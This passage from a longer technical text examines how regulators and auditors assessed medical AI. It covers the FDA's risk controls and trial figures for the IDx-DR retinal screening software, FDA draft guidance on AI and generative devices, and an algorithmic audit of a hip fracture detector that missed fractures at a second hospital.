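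A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality and indicates whether new ones are needed. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then look for particular signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned component combines their findings into a single result, which states whether more than mild retinopathy was detected. If the photographs are still too poor after repeated attempts, the software reports that instead.

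### Three risks and their mitigations

IDx applied through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. The FDA had to decide whether its general rules, together with "special controls" for this type of device, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The agency's decision summary for the application, DEN180001, appears in full in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. It lists these risks to health:

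| Identified risk | Required mitigation |
|---|---|
| A false positive leads to unnecessary medical procedures, because the diagnostic algorithm or other software fails | Clinical performance testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; a protocol for changes to technical specifications |
| A false negative delays further evaluation or treatment, for the same reasons | All of the above, and labelling |
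| The operator fails to provide images of the required quality | Labelling, training and human factors validation testing |

IDx also submitted a longer hazard analysis, covering hazards such as cyberattacks and failed components. But the first two rows cover both ways in which the diagnosis can be wrong, and the main mitigation for each is clinical testing. This is an odd kind of risk control under ISO 14971, because a trial does not change the software in the way that adding a cut-off circuit to a pump makes an overdose less likely. The trial protects patients by showing how often the software is wrong, so that the FDA can refuse a device that is wrong too often.

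The special controls also apply to later devices of the same type. Manufacturers must report a confidence interval for every performance figure and test how much results vary with the user and the camera. They must also justify any assumption that samples from the same patient are independent. The same independence problem arises with video frames of a single stop sign.

IDx set its own target for the third risk. After a four-hour course, operators who had never photographed an eye had to obtain four good images from at least 80 per cent of patients. In the trial, they did so for 96 per cent.

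### The trial and its two sets of targets

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff at each practice tested them with IDx-DR. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic photographs with a different camera and scanned the centre of the retina with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows swelling in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs on an established severity scale. The trial counted their majority grade for the worse eye as the correct answer, or reference standard.

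The photographers and readers did not know the software's results. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

The trial had two main measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.

Here "the disease" means retinopathy that is more than mild, including swelling near the centre of the retina. A test needs targets for both sensitivity and specificity, because software that referred everyone would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

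Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system beat the targets IDx had discussed with the FDA in advance, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. To succeed, however, the trial's statistical tests had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The researchers assumed the higher figures when they calculated how many patients they needed.

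| | Must rule out anything below | Target | Observed | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.1% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.5% |

The specificity result is well above both thresholds. The sensitivity result is above 85 per cent, but its lower limit is below, so the trial is good evidence that the true sensitivity exceeds 75 per cent but doesn't establish that it exceeds 85. To establish that with the same observed sensitivity, IDx would have needed about 730 people with the disease, nearly four times as many as it had.

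The difference matters most for the 40 patients for whom the reading centre had no complete grade. If the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would fall to 80.7 per cent, below the target but still high enough to pass the test.

### Errors per 1,000 people

The trial had 819 people with both a result and a reference grade, and 198 of them had the disease. That is a prevalence of 24.2 per cent, although both the paper and the decision summary print 23.8. Scaled to 1,000 people, the results are:

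| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to an eye specialist | 211 | 79 | 290 |
| Not referred | 31 | 679 | 710 |

So for every 1,000 people screened, the software misses 31 who have the disease and refers 79 who do not. About 73 per cent of the people it refers have the disease, as do about 4 per cent of those it clears.

These counts depend on prevalence as well as the software. Partway through the study, the researchers began to look for patients with high blood sugar because they needed more cases. Of the 500 people who joined without this selection, 97 (19.4 per cent) had the disease, which is probably closer to the rate in an ordinary practice. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity give 24 missed cases and 84 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 people.

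The table also leaves out 33 people whose photographs the software rejected for poor quality. Ten of them had the disease. The labelling includes an instruction to retest such patients immediately or refer them. If the practices had referred all 33, the overall sensitivity would have been 88.0 per cent and the specificity 86.3 per cent. Withholding a result therefore leads to some extra referrals, but it doesn't add to the missed cases as long as the doctor follows the instruction.

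### What takes the place of a specification

As with a pedestrian detector, nobody can write a complete specification of IDx-DR. The FDA instead accepted a description of where the software may be used, a method for determining the right answer for each patient, and a target for how often the software must match that answer.

The intended use of IDx-DR defines the conditions for using it, as the operational design domain does for a car. The device is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it works with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. Under its labelling, it must not be used to look for other eye diseases. Most of these conditions are easier for a clinic to check than a car's operating conditions are for the car. For example, a receptionist can confirm a patient's age and diabetes diagnosis, while a car has to estimate how thick the fog is.

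The reference standard for the correct diagnosis is also stronger than its counterpart in a car. The severity scale has written criteria, and specialists had used it for decades. People still have to judge the images, so the trial used three readers. The reference standard drew on better images than the software received, covering more than twice as much of the retina, so it could reveal disease that was not visible in the software's images. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97 per cent in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same images that the software received. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87 per cent in the trial partly to the stricter standard, and partly to novice operators and a less selected group of patients.

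The figure is the weakest of the three. According to the trial report, the targets reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements." They were not derived from an acceptable number of people losing their sight. In the terms of ISO 14971, the trial gives an estimate of P1, the probability of the hazardous situation, which is that a person leaves with a wrongly reassuring result. This happens to about 1 person in 33. P2 is the probability that such a person loses some sight because of the delay. The FDA discusses P2 but does not quantify it, so the summary contains no probability of harm to compare with a criterion.

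The agency had a reason to accept imperfect sensitivity. Earlier studies had tested eye specialists who examined the eye through a lens, judging them against the same severity scale. The specialists' average sensitivities were 33, 34 and 73 per cent. The studies involved different patients, so they don't prove that the software is better than a specialist, but they make it hard to argue that 87 per cent is too low for a family doctor's office.

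### Who is inside the average

As with the stop signs, an average doesn't show where the errors fall. With 25 misses among 198 people, sensitivity is 87.4 per cent no matter which people are missed.

The average makes IDx-DR look worse than it is in one respect, because nearly all the cases the software missed were at the milder end of the severity scale. It found everyone at or above level 43, including all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. A risk analysis that counted misses by severity would therefore rate the device more favourably than the average does.

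Because of swelling at the centre of the retina, the OCT scans put 13 people into the sight-threatening group who would have been left out on the photographs alone. The software missed three of them. The trial's main result is based on the photographs, so it could count such a miss as a correct answer. When the researchers included the OCT findings in the reference standard, sensitivity was 85.9 per cent.

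Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but with 25 misses, the trial could have detected only large differences. Twelve of the 819 people were Asian, and at the trial's prevalence only about three of them would have had the disease. About 56 of the 231 Black participants would have had it, enough to estimate sensitivity in that group to within roughly 9 percentage points. The researchers also argue that the detectors look for signs such as bleeding, which are the same in every ethnic group, so the software should have less opportunity to learn an irrelevant feature. This argument is plausible and gives a reason for confidence that an average alone does not, but it is still a prediction about groups that the trial hardly tested.

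Specificity was higher in people over 65. The researchers think the cause is a shiny membrane on the surface of younger retinas, which can resemble fatty deposits. They could suggest this explanation only because they knew what each detector was designed to detect. Under ISO 21448, the membrane would be a triggering condition.

The trial also had no usable result for 73 of the 892 people who completed it. The analysis leaves out 29 per cent of the people whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Cataracts are common in older people with diabetes, so the headline figures represent the patients whose eyes are easiest to photograph slightly better than they represent all the patients a clinic would screen.

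### Whether a second test would catch the misses

The FDA tolerates some false negatives because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a patient whom the software misses this year can be tested again. Some of these patients will also see an eye specialist for their annual examination. The agency concludes that the benefits of early detection outweigh the risks.

The value of a second test depends on why the first one failed. If misses were independent, a second round of screening would reduce 31 missed cases per 1,000 people to about four. But IDx-DR is very consistent. In a separate study, staff put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, with different operators and two cameras. The software gave 23 of them the same result every time, and the last person the same result nine times out of ten. A second test of an unchanged eye will therefore probably repeat the mistake.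 Later screening helps the patient mainly because the disease gets worse and becomes easier to see. That may well be soon enough, since the software found all the advanced cases, but it depends on how fast the disease progresses.

The annual visit to a specialist is a weaker safeguard, because the device is meant for people who don't make that visit. Some patients might even skip an appointment after a reassuring result. To address this, the special controls require the labelling to include a warning that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical.

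These points do not refute the FDA's conclusion. An 87 per cent chance of detection is a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise have had no examination, and the choice between the device and an examination depends on how many such patients a clinic has.

### Risks when nothing has failed

The FDA's special controls of 2018 cover one type of device. Its draft guidance of January 2025 addresses the same problems for any AI-enabled device and recommends what manufacturers should submit. It recommends that manufacturers identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, as ISO 14971 already requires. The FDA took this wording from a 1996 rule that is older than any of these devices, but it suits learned components well. A server failure that returns another patient's result is a fault condition, while a diseased eye missed by IDx-DR working as designed is a hazard in normal conditions.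 On the trial's figures, such a miss happens 31 times in 1,000.

The draft emphasises risks from missing or unclear information. Users who don't realise that a device performs worse on some subtypes of a disease, or don't understand how it reached its answer, may fail to notice when it isn't working properly. The FDA wants manufacturers to treat these like any other risks, explain how they control them, and consider everything users have to know as well as everything they have to do.

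The retinal trial shows how such a risk arises. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect this sign, so the six misses are not errors under its intended use. But a patient who is told that the test found nothing may reasonably assume that it checked for every eye disease. Making the algorithm more accurate would not remove this hazard, and the 2018 labelling already included a warning to doctors about it.

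Much of the rest of the draft concerns data. A model can learn features of a particular scanner or clinic that have nothing to do with the disease. The FDA's example is a set of skin cancer photographs in which a ruler lies beside the cancers. A model trained on them may rely on the ruler, and it will still score highly if the test photographs contain rulers too. The agency therefore asks whether the test data come from different clinical sites and whether the developers had any access to them. It also recommends that the test data represent the people the device is intended for. A device and a hospital may also define "sex" differently, one using the sex at birth and the other what the patient reports.

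These are recommendations, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency was also slow to finish them. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on its second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top list for the following 12 months on 1 October 2026. The document was apparently still a draft in late November 2026.

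### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A trial tests one version of a model. IDx-DR was locked during its trial, but the FDA expected the company to improve it. The special controls require a protocol that states how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change above that level needs a new submission to the FDA.

The FDA has since gone further with predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a further version issued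 in August 2025 also explains when a change still requires a new application.

A plan sets out the changes, the way the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effect on risk. For a retinal device it might contain entries like these, which are invented:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the detectors on more photographs from the same camera |
| Test | Compare the old and new versions on 400 people with the disease and 1,200 without it, none of whom the developers have seen |
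| Condition for release | Sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 82.5% |
| Outside the plan | A new camera, patients under 22, or any other eye disease |

Such a plan is a partial specification of changes to the model, not of its behaviour. It works well for the last row, because anyone can tell whether the camera is new. The condition for release is an average, so it can hide a change in which patients the device misses. Suppose the old version missed 50 of the 400 people and the new version also misses 50, but 30 of these are people the old version would have found. Sensitivity is 87.5 per cent both times, and the plan would allow the release. Doctors who had learned where the old version was unreliable would now be wrong about the new one. The company could guard against this by also limiting the number of newly missed patients and setting a limit for each important group.

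A successor to IDx-DR changed too much for a plan like the invented one to cover. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, paired an improved version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, and its pictures have less contrast and show less of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company paid for a new study at eight primary care practices in 2023, with endpoints the researchers registered in advance.

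### Devices whose use is hard to confine

IDx-DR accepts four photographs from one camera and can give only three answers. A medical device built on a generative model, which composes new text or images, may accept almost any question, perform several tasks and answer the same question differently on different days. No device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, but the FDA had begun to ask how it should assess one.

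The FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose a policy change. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the risks raised in the paper include uncertainty about the true bounds of a device's intended use.

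That uncertainty undermines the method the FDA used for IDx-DR. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease, among those for whom the device is intended, whom the device correctly identifies. Suppose a company offers a conversational device that advises people with diabetes about their eyes. A user mentions blurred vision, then asks whether to change her insulin dose, then says that her left arm feels weak. The company can label the device as only for questions about eyes, but the device will still reply to the third message, which might describe a stroke. Nobody knows how often users will send such messages, so nobody can say which test questions would be representative of actual use.

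The paper's first proposal is to sort functions along two axes. One is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is what the function does, for which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels. The examples here are invented:

| Activity | Example for a patient with diabetes |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Displays a risk score for eye disease |
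| Directs action | Tells the doctor to refer the patient today |
| Takes action under a clinician's supervision | Prepares the referral, which a nurse approves |
| Fully autonomous | Sends the referral itself |

Lenz, who advises device companies on regulation, compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, since a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees it. The comparison is only partly right, because the activity axis indicates whether somebody could stop an error but not how often the device makes one. Two devices in the same position could differ a hundredfold in their error rates. The axes are closer to an ASIL in this respect, which also leaves out the probability that the software will fail. The FDA can use them to decide how much evidence to demand, but not as a substitute for that evidence. A device also gets credit on the axes for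 supervision that may not happen in practice, as it largely didn't before the Tempe crash.

The second proposal, which Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* calls a "competency assessment", borrows from the way doctors qualify. Since nobody can test every input, the manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks, which are reusable sets of questions about clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and the ability to handle unfamiliar cases. It would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, which might mean running the device on old patient records, letting it work silently alongside clinicians, or having actors play patients. Some devices would need a prospective study like the one for IDx-DR.

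Nobody has a complete specification of a good doctor either, but examinations work for people partly because examiners know how human abilities go together. Someone who can manage a complicated insulin regime can almost certainly recognise a stroke. A model's abilities may not go together in the same way, so a high score is weaker evidence of how it would perform on questions outside the test than it would be for a person.

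Lenz thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, which may confuse more than they clarify. Her more serious objection is that acceptance criteria should come from a device's design inputs, the requirements its developers start from. The paper doesn't discuss how a company should write these for a device with varied outputs, a question she argues should come before any discussion of risk or testing. The problem is again the lack of a specification. IDx could use an established severity scale to define a right answer, but a conversational device has nothing comparable for most of what it might be asked.

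RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, was more favourable than Lenz. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance", although the Chamber wants the FDA to refine them and exclude software that the law does not define as a medical device.

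The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that it has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring is already difficult with IDx-DR. A specialist discovers a false positive when examining the patient, but a patient with a false negative goes home without that examination. To find about 40 missed cases, a manufacturer would have to arrange full eye examinations for 1,000 people whom the software had cleared. The discussion paper suggests that clinicians review samples of a generative device's outputs, and those samples would also have to include answers that nobody had complained about.

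## A hip fracture detector and the search for its failures

An accuracy trial like the one for IDx-DR measures how often software is wrong. A hospital also needs to know which patients it is wrong about and how bad its worst mistakes are. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) examined both in a neural network that finds broken hips in X-rays. The network outscored five radiologists, and the researchers then reviewed each of its errors. They worked with stored X-rays, before any hospital had used the network on patients.

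### X-rays with known outcomes

The network looks for breaks in the thigh bone near the hip joint. These are common in older people, and a late diagnosis can mean a longer hospital stay or an earlier death. Up to a tenth of patients with a suspected fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and need further scans, but only about a third of these patients have a fracture. The researchers hoped the network could settle more cases from the first X-ray.

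They collected frontal X-rays of the pelvis taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia between 2005 and 2015, and divided each into a left and a right hip. They left out 18,981 hips, 27 per cent of the total, that contained metal from earlier surgery. Excluding these hips made the task easier but restricted the intended use. They used 45,786 of the remaining 50,363 hips for development and 4,577, all from emergency patients, for testing. No patient appeared in both sets.

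The researchers used X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up to decide which hips were broken. Surgeons had operated on 585 of the 640 fractures in the test set, so the right answer for most fractures rests on what surgeons treated, whereas in the retinal trial it rested on experts' grading of images. It is fairly clear whether the network was right about each patient, even though nobody can write a rule for identifying a fracture from pixels.

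### Comparison with radiologists

The network gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. The researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen intact hip. On 200 fractures and 200 intact hips from the test set, the network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969.

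The researchers used development data to set the threshold for turning the network's output into a yes or no at 0.62. At that threshold the network found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm, for a sensitivity of 95.5 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. The best figures for any radiologist were 94.5 and 97.5 per cent, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to two patients.

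The comparison also depends on how the researchers scored uncertain answers. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the main analysis counted as a missed fracture. That suits a study about avoiding extra scans, but in a hospital such a patient would get a scan and probably a correct diagnosis. When the researchers counted these answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval that includes the network's result. The study is good evidence that the network is more decisive than radiologists on a single X-ray, but weaker evidence that it would miss fewer fractures in practice.

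### The same network at Stanford

The researchers then tested the unchanged network on 40 fractures and 41 intact hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was 0.980, which is not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the threshold of 0.62, the network found only 30 of the 40 fractures, or 75 per cent. Although the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate extends only to about 87 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the low rate.

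The problem did not show in the AUC because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every score at a new hospital were a tenth of what it would have been in Adelaide. Fractures would still rank above intact hips and the AUC would not change, but a fracture that used to score 0.9 would score 0.09 and fall below the threshold.

To bring sensitivity back above 95 per cent at Stanford, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. The next table applies the published rates to 1,000 hips, of which 140 are broken, the same proportion as in the Adelaide test set. The first row uses the results for all 4,577 test hips.

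| Hospital and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 0.62 | 94.5% | 99.1% | 8 | 8 |
| Stanford, 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% | 35 | 0 |
| Stanford, 0.0001 | 97.4% | 87.8% | 4 | 105 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the first Stanford result would make the network clinically unusable there, and that each new hospital would need its own threshold. They attribute the lower specificity after the change to the network being slightly worse at telling fractures from intact hips. But 105 false alarms instead of 8 is a large increase for an emergency department. The figures may also overstate how well the new threshold works, because the researchers chose and tested it on the same 81 X-rays.

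The team had no reasonable explanation for the shift, according to Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), which includes a draft of the paper. A hospital can still correct the threshold using X-rays with known outcomes, but it would need about 200 confirmed fractures to measure a sensitivity of about 95 per cent to within 3 percentage points. Without an explanation, it also cannot tell whether a new X-ray machine would shift the scores again.

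### How the audit works

The audit follows the method in *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which adapts a general framework for auditing AI. Oakden-Rayner worked on both the audit and the method. Developers and hospitals can both use the method, but only developers can change the model, while hospitals can only change how their staff use it.

Liu and colleagues define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, or a correct output that the system produced for a bad reason, such as identifying skin cancer by a surgeon's pen mark. A failure mode is a tendency to make errors under particular conditions, so an error does not necessarily belong to one.

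The work has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down the intended use and the intended impact. The hip network is meant to detect fractures so that doctors can admit the patient under an orthopaedic team, which should shorten the wait for surgery. The auditors also name any outcome so serious that it must never happen.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the route from the X-ray machine to the treatment decision, and identify where the network could go wrong and who might notice. They then carry out an FMEA, which ranks the possible failures.
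3. **Artefact collection.** They gather test data, records of how the developers built the model and earlier results. Training data has low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on it and still do badly in use.
4. **Testing.** They examine known errors, measure performance in subgroups and, if they can, alter inputs to provoke mistakes.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the intended use, choose risk controls and decide whether the system is fit to use. They also plan the next audit.

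Testing starts with exploratory error analysis. A specialist reviews every false positive and false negative, looking for features that several errors share and for any error that seems surprising. If a pattern appears, the auditors label every case in the test set that has the feature and calculate the error rate among those cases.

For subgroup testing, the auditors choose the groups in advance. Some groups are based on data in patient records, such as age and sex, while others require a specialist to label the images by hand. Liu and colleagues describe a network that detected collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. The network had partly learned to detect the drain, which is used to treat a collapsed lung, so it did worst on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

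In adversarial testing, auditors deliberately change an image and check whether the model's answer changes. Liu and colleagues cite tests showing that left and right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. The hip paper reports no adversarial tests. One might have helped with the Stanford puzzle. The researchers could have altered the contrast of Adelaide X-rays to resemble Stanford's and checked whether the scores fell.

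### One row of the FMEA

The auditors scored each failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for how often it would occur. A severity of 4 means possible injury or death, or an extreme loss of trust. Occurrence ranges from 1, no more than once in six months, to 4, several times a day. They left out the usual third score, for difficulty of detection, because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so the scores would have been much the same.

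The following row is reconstructed from the published results, and its scores are illustrative. It covers hips with abnormal bone, including bone distorted by Paget's disease, a disorder of bone growth.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Report a fracture when the hip is broken |
| Failure mode | Reports no fracture in a broken hip with abnormal bone |
| Possible cause | Too few such bones in the training data |
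| Effect | The doctor sends the patient home, and surgery comes late |
| Severity | 4, because the delay could contribute to death |
| Occurrence | 2, for about five X-rays a year |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 = 8, out of a possible 16 |
| Risk control | A radiologist reads these X-rays without the network's answer |

The occurrence score comes from two misses of this kind among 200 fractures. The Adelaide data contain about 500 X-rays of fractured hips a year, so a miss rate of 1 per cent would mean about five misses a year. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, the true number could easily be one or fifteen a year.

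The explanation that the network was trained on too few abnormal bones is also a guess. If abnormal bones were as common in the development data as in the 400 test hips, the training set included nearly 700 of them. Retraining on more examples is the obvious remedy, but it may not work if a shortage was not the cause.

The risk control depends on someone recognising the abnormal bone before the doctor sees the network's answer. Metal implants are easy to recognise, and the developers already filter them out with other networks. Recognising Paget's disease requires a trained reader or another learned component, which would have failures of its own. Liu and colleagues note more generally that a hospital can exclude patients from a system only if staff can identify them beforehand, and that the excluded patients may then receive worse care than everyone else.

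They also warn against treating the risk priority number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. The number only ranks what the team should look at first. A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 still has to estimate the probability of harm and compare it with a criterion, and neither paper does this for the hip network.

### Failures that nobody had listed

A team could have predicted several of the network's weaknesses without running it:

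| Weakness | Known before testing? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hips with metal implants | Yes, and the developers excluded them | Not tested |
| Subtle fractures | Yes, because they are hard for people too | AUC 0.964, against 0.982 for radiologists |
| Patients over 80 | Yes, from ordinary practice | AUC 0.988, against 0.967 for radiologists |
| A different hospital | Yes, but not what would change | AUC held up, but sensitivity fell to 75% |
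| Abnormal bone | A radiologist might have thought of it, but it was not among the groups chosen in advance | Errors in 3 of 6 hips |
| An obviously displaced fracture | No | One miss |

A team could also have listed the use of irrelevant clues, because Badgeley, Zech and colleagues had already described that failure in the same kind of network in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019).

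Subtle fractures were the only group in which the radiologists had a higher AUC than the network, but the group contained just nine fractures. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because hospitals would most want help with difficult X-rays. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes a newer network, OccuNet, which researchers tested on fractures that were unclear on the first X-ray but confirmed by a later scan. OccuNet did better than radiologists and emergency doctors, and its developers now want to test it in clinical use.

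A radiologist noticed the abnormal bones while reviewing the errors. The network was wrong about three of the six hips in this group, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm. Its error rate across all 400 hips was 2.5 per cent. If somebody had defined the group beforehand, the chance of at least three of the ten errors falling in it by luck would have been roughly 1 in 4,600. But the radiologist defined it after seeing the errors, which makes such a cluster much less surprising. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the finding as a lead to follow up, and six hips are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

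The missed displaced fracture is stranger, because the broken pieces had moved well out of line and a doctor would normally see this at once. Heat maps that estimate which parts of an image influenced the network often highlighted the inner edge of the bone, where radiologists check for a smooth curve called Shenton's line. In this X-ray, the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve, which may be why the network classified the hip as intact. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, since such maps can mislead and they had a single example.

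The subgroup tests could not have revealed this error. The network's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, but a fracture can score below the chosen threshold of 0.62, and so be missed, yet still score above all the intact hips. Reporting each group's sensitivity at that threshold would have shown the error.

The auditors could also have examined more errors. They looked at the ten from the 400 hips that the radiologists had read, but the network had processed all 4,577 test hips and, at the published rates, made about 70 errors. Reviewing them all would have taken a radiologist longer, but it would have given much better evidence about abnormal bones and shown whether the displaced fracture was an isolated case.

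### Guides to machine learning hazards

Medical device companies can use published guidance when planning such a search. In 2022, AAMI, which publishes the US edition of ISO 14971, issued CR34971, a consensus report on applying that standard to AI and machine learning. AAMI and the British standards body BSI followed it with a joint guide, BS/AAMI 34971, in 2023. ISO/TS 24971-2 is the international guidance on the same subject.

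These guides leave the ISO 14971 process unchanged. They add examples of what can go wrong with a learned component, mainly concerning data, bias, drift, overtrust and autonomy. The title of ISO's guide refers to machine learning, which ordinarily includes generative models, but the guide's scope clause determines whether the maker of a generative device can rely on the guide.

The hip network shows what each theme can contribute. The questions below are illustrative and do not come from the guides.

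| Hazard type | Question for the hip network | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which kinds of bone are rare or badly labelled? | Errors in half of the six abnormal hips |
| Bias | Does it do worse for some groups of patients? | Little difference by sex, slightly worse over 80, and no data on race |
| Drift | Do the scores change with a new machine, hospital or year? | A large shift between two hospitals, and no test of change over time at one hospital |
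| Overtrust | Will a doctor accept "no fracture" against the evidence of the X-ray? | Not tested |
| Autonomy | What happens if nobody checks the answer? | Not tested |

The last two questions matter most for the displaced fracture. A doctor who looks carefully at the X-ray will see the break and ignore the network, but one who has watched the network be right for months may only glance at the image. Emergency staff also often begin treatment before a radiologist has written a report. The same error could be harmless in one hospital and dangerous in another, and a study in which the network and the doctors read the X-rays separately cannot measure that difference.

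### Can a list of hazards replace a specification?

A list of hazard types works more like the guide words in a HAZOP than like a specification. Engineers using it have to know for themselves which outputs are wrong.

Such a list would have pointed towards most of what the audit found. A radiologist asked which bone conditions are rare could name Paget's disease in a few minutes. Somebody could then have collected 100 X-rays of it before testing, instead of finding six afterwards. A list also takes much less work than an audit, and it covers problems such as overtrust that no specification of the network would include.

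The list falls short with the Stanford result because it covers where to look but leaves the team to decide what would count as a bad result. A team that asked about new hospitals, tested the detector at one and obtained an AUC of 0.980 could reasonably have considered the question answered. To see the problem, it needed a requirement such as "sensitivity shall be at least 90 per cent at every hospital, at the threshold in use".

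The displaced fracture is harder still, because it fits none of the five types until someone knows why the network missed it. Oakden-Rayner explains that such errors are likely to exist because the same training data allow a network to solve its task in many ways, only some of which resemble what a person does. Two networks, or two versions of one network, could have the same accuracy and pass the same checklist while failing on different patients, so the auditors should repeat the audit after retraining.

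Studying errors can reveal these failures only if the test set contains them. As with rare triggering conditions on the road, a random sample of 400 hips would probably include none with a feature that occurs in one hip in 1,000. An auditor might also miss a pattern that appeared only once.

A catalogue of hazards therefore cannot replace a specification. For the hip network, surgical records and follow-up partly serve as one, because they show which individual answers were wrong. The catalogue helps the team choose what to test, and error analysis finds some of the hazards missing from it. An unknown number of failure modes can still go undetected, so the network also needs a trial in clinical use, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned a randomised one.

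### The EU's risk management duty

The EU AI Act will legally require part of this work for medical devices. It classes an AI device as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to approve it under EU device law. Software that helps to diagnose fractures would normally qualify.

Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life. The maker must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Companies can include this work in the risk management they already do under device law.

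The duty overlaps heavily with ISO 14971, but it also covers fundamental rights, which go beyond the standard's definition of harm as injury or damage to health. For the hip network, a company would have to consider whether patients of some ethnic groups receive less accurate diagnoses. The Adelaide researchers could not test this because they had no access to data on their patients' race or ethnicity.

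The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amending legislation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Until then, device makers have to manage risks under the existing device rules.

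The duty may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Article 9 would then affect a fracture detector only to the extent that the EU wrote similar requirements into its device rules.

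## A sepsis treatment model trained around listed hazards

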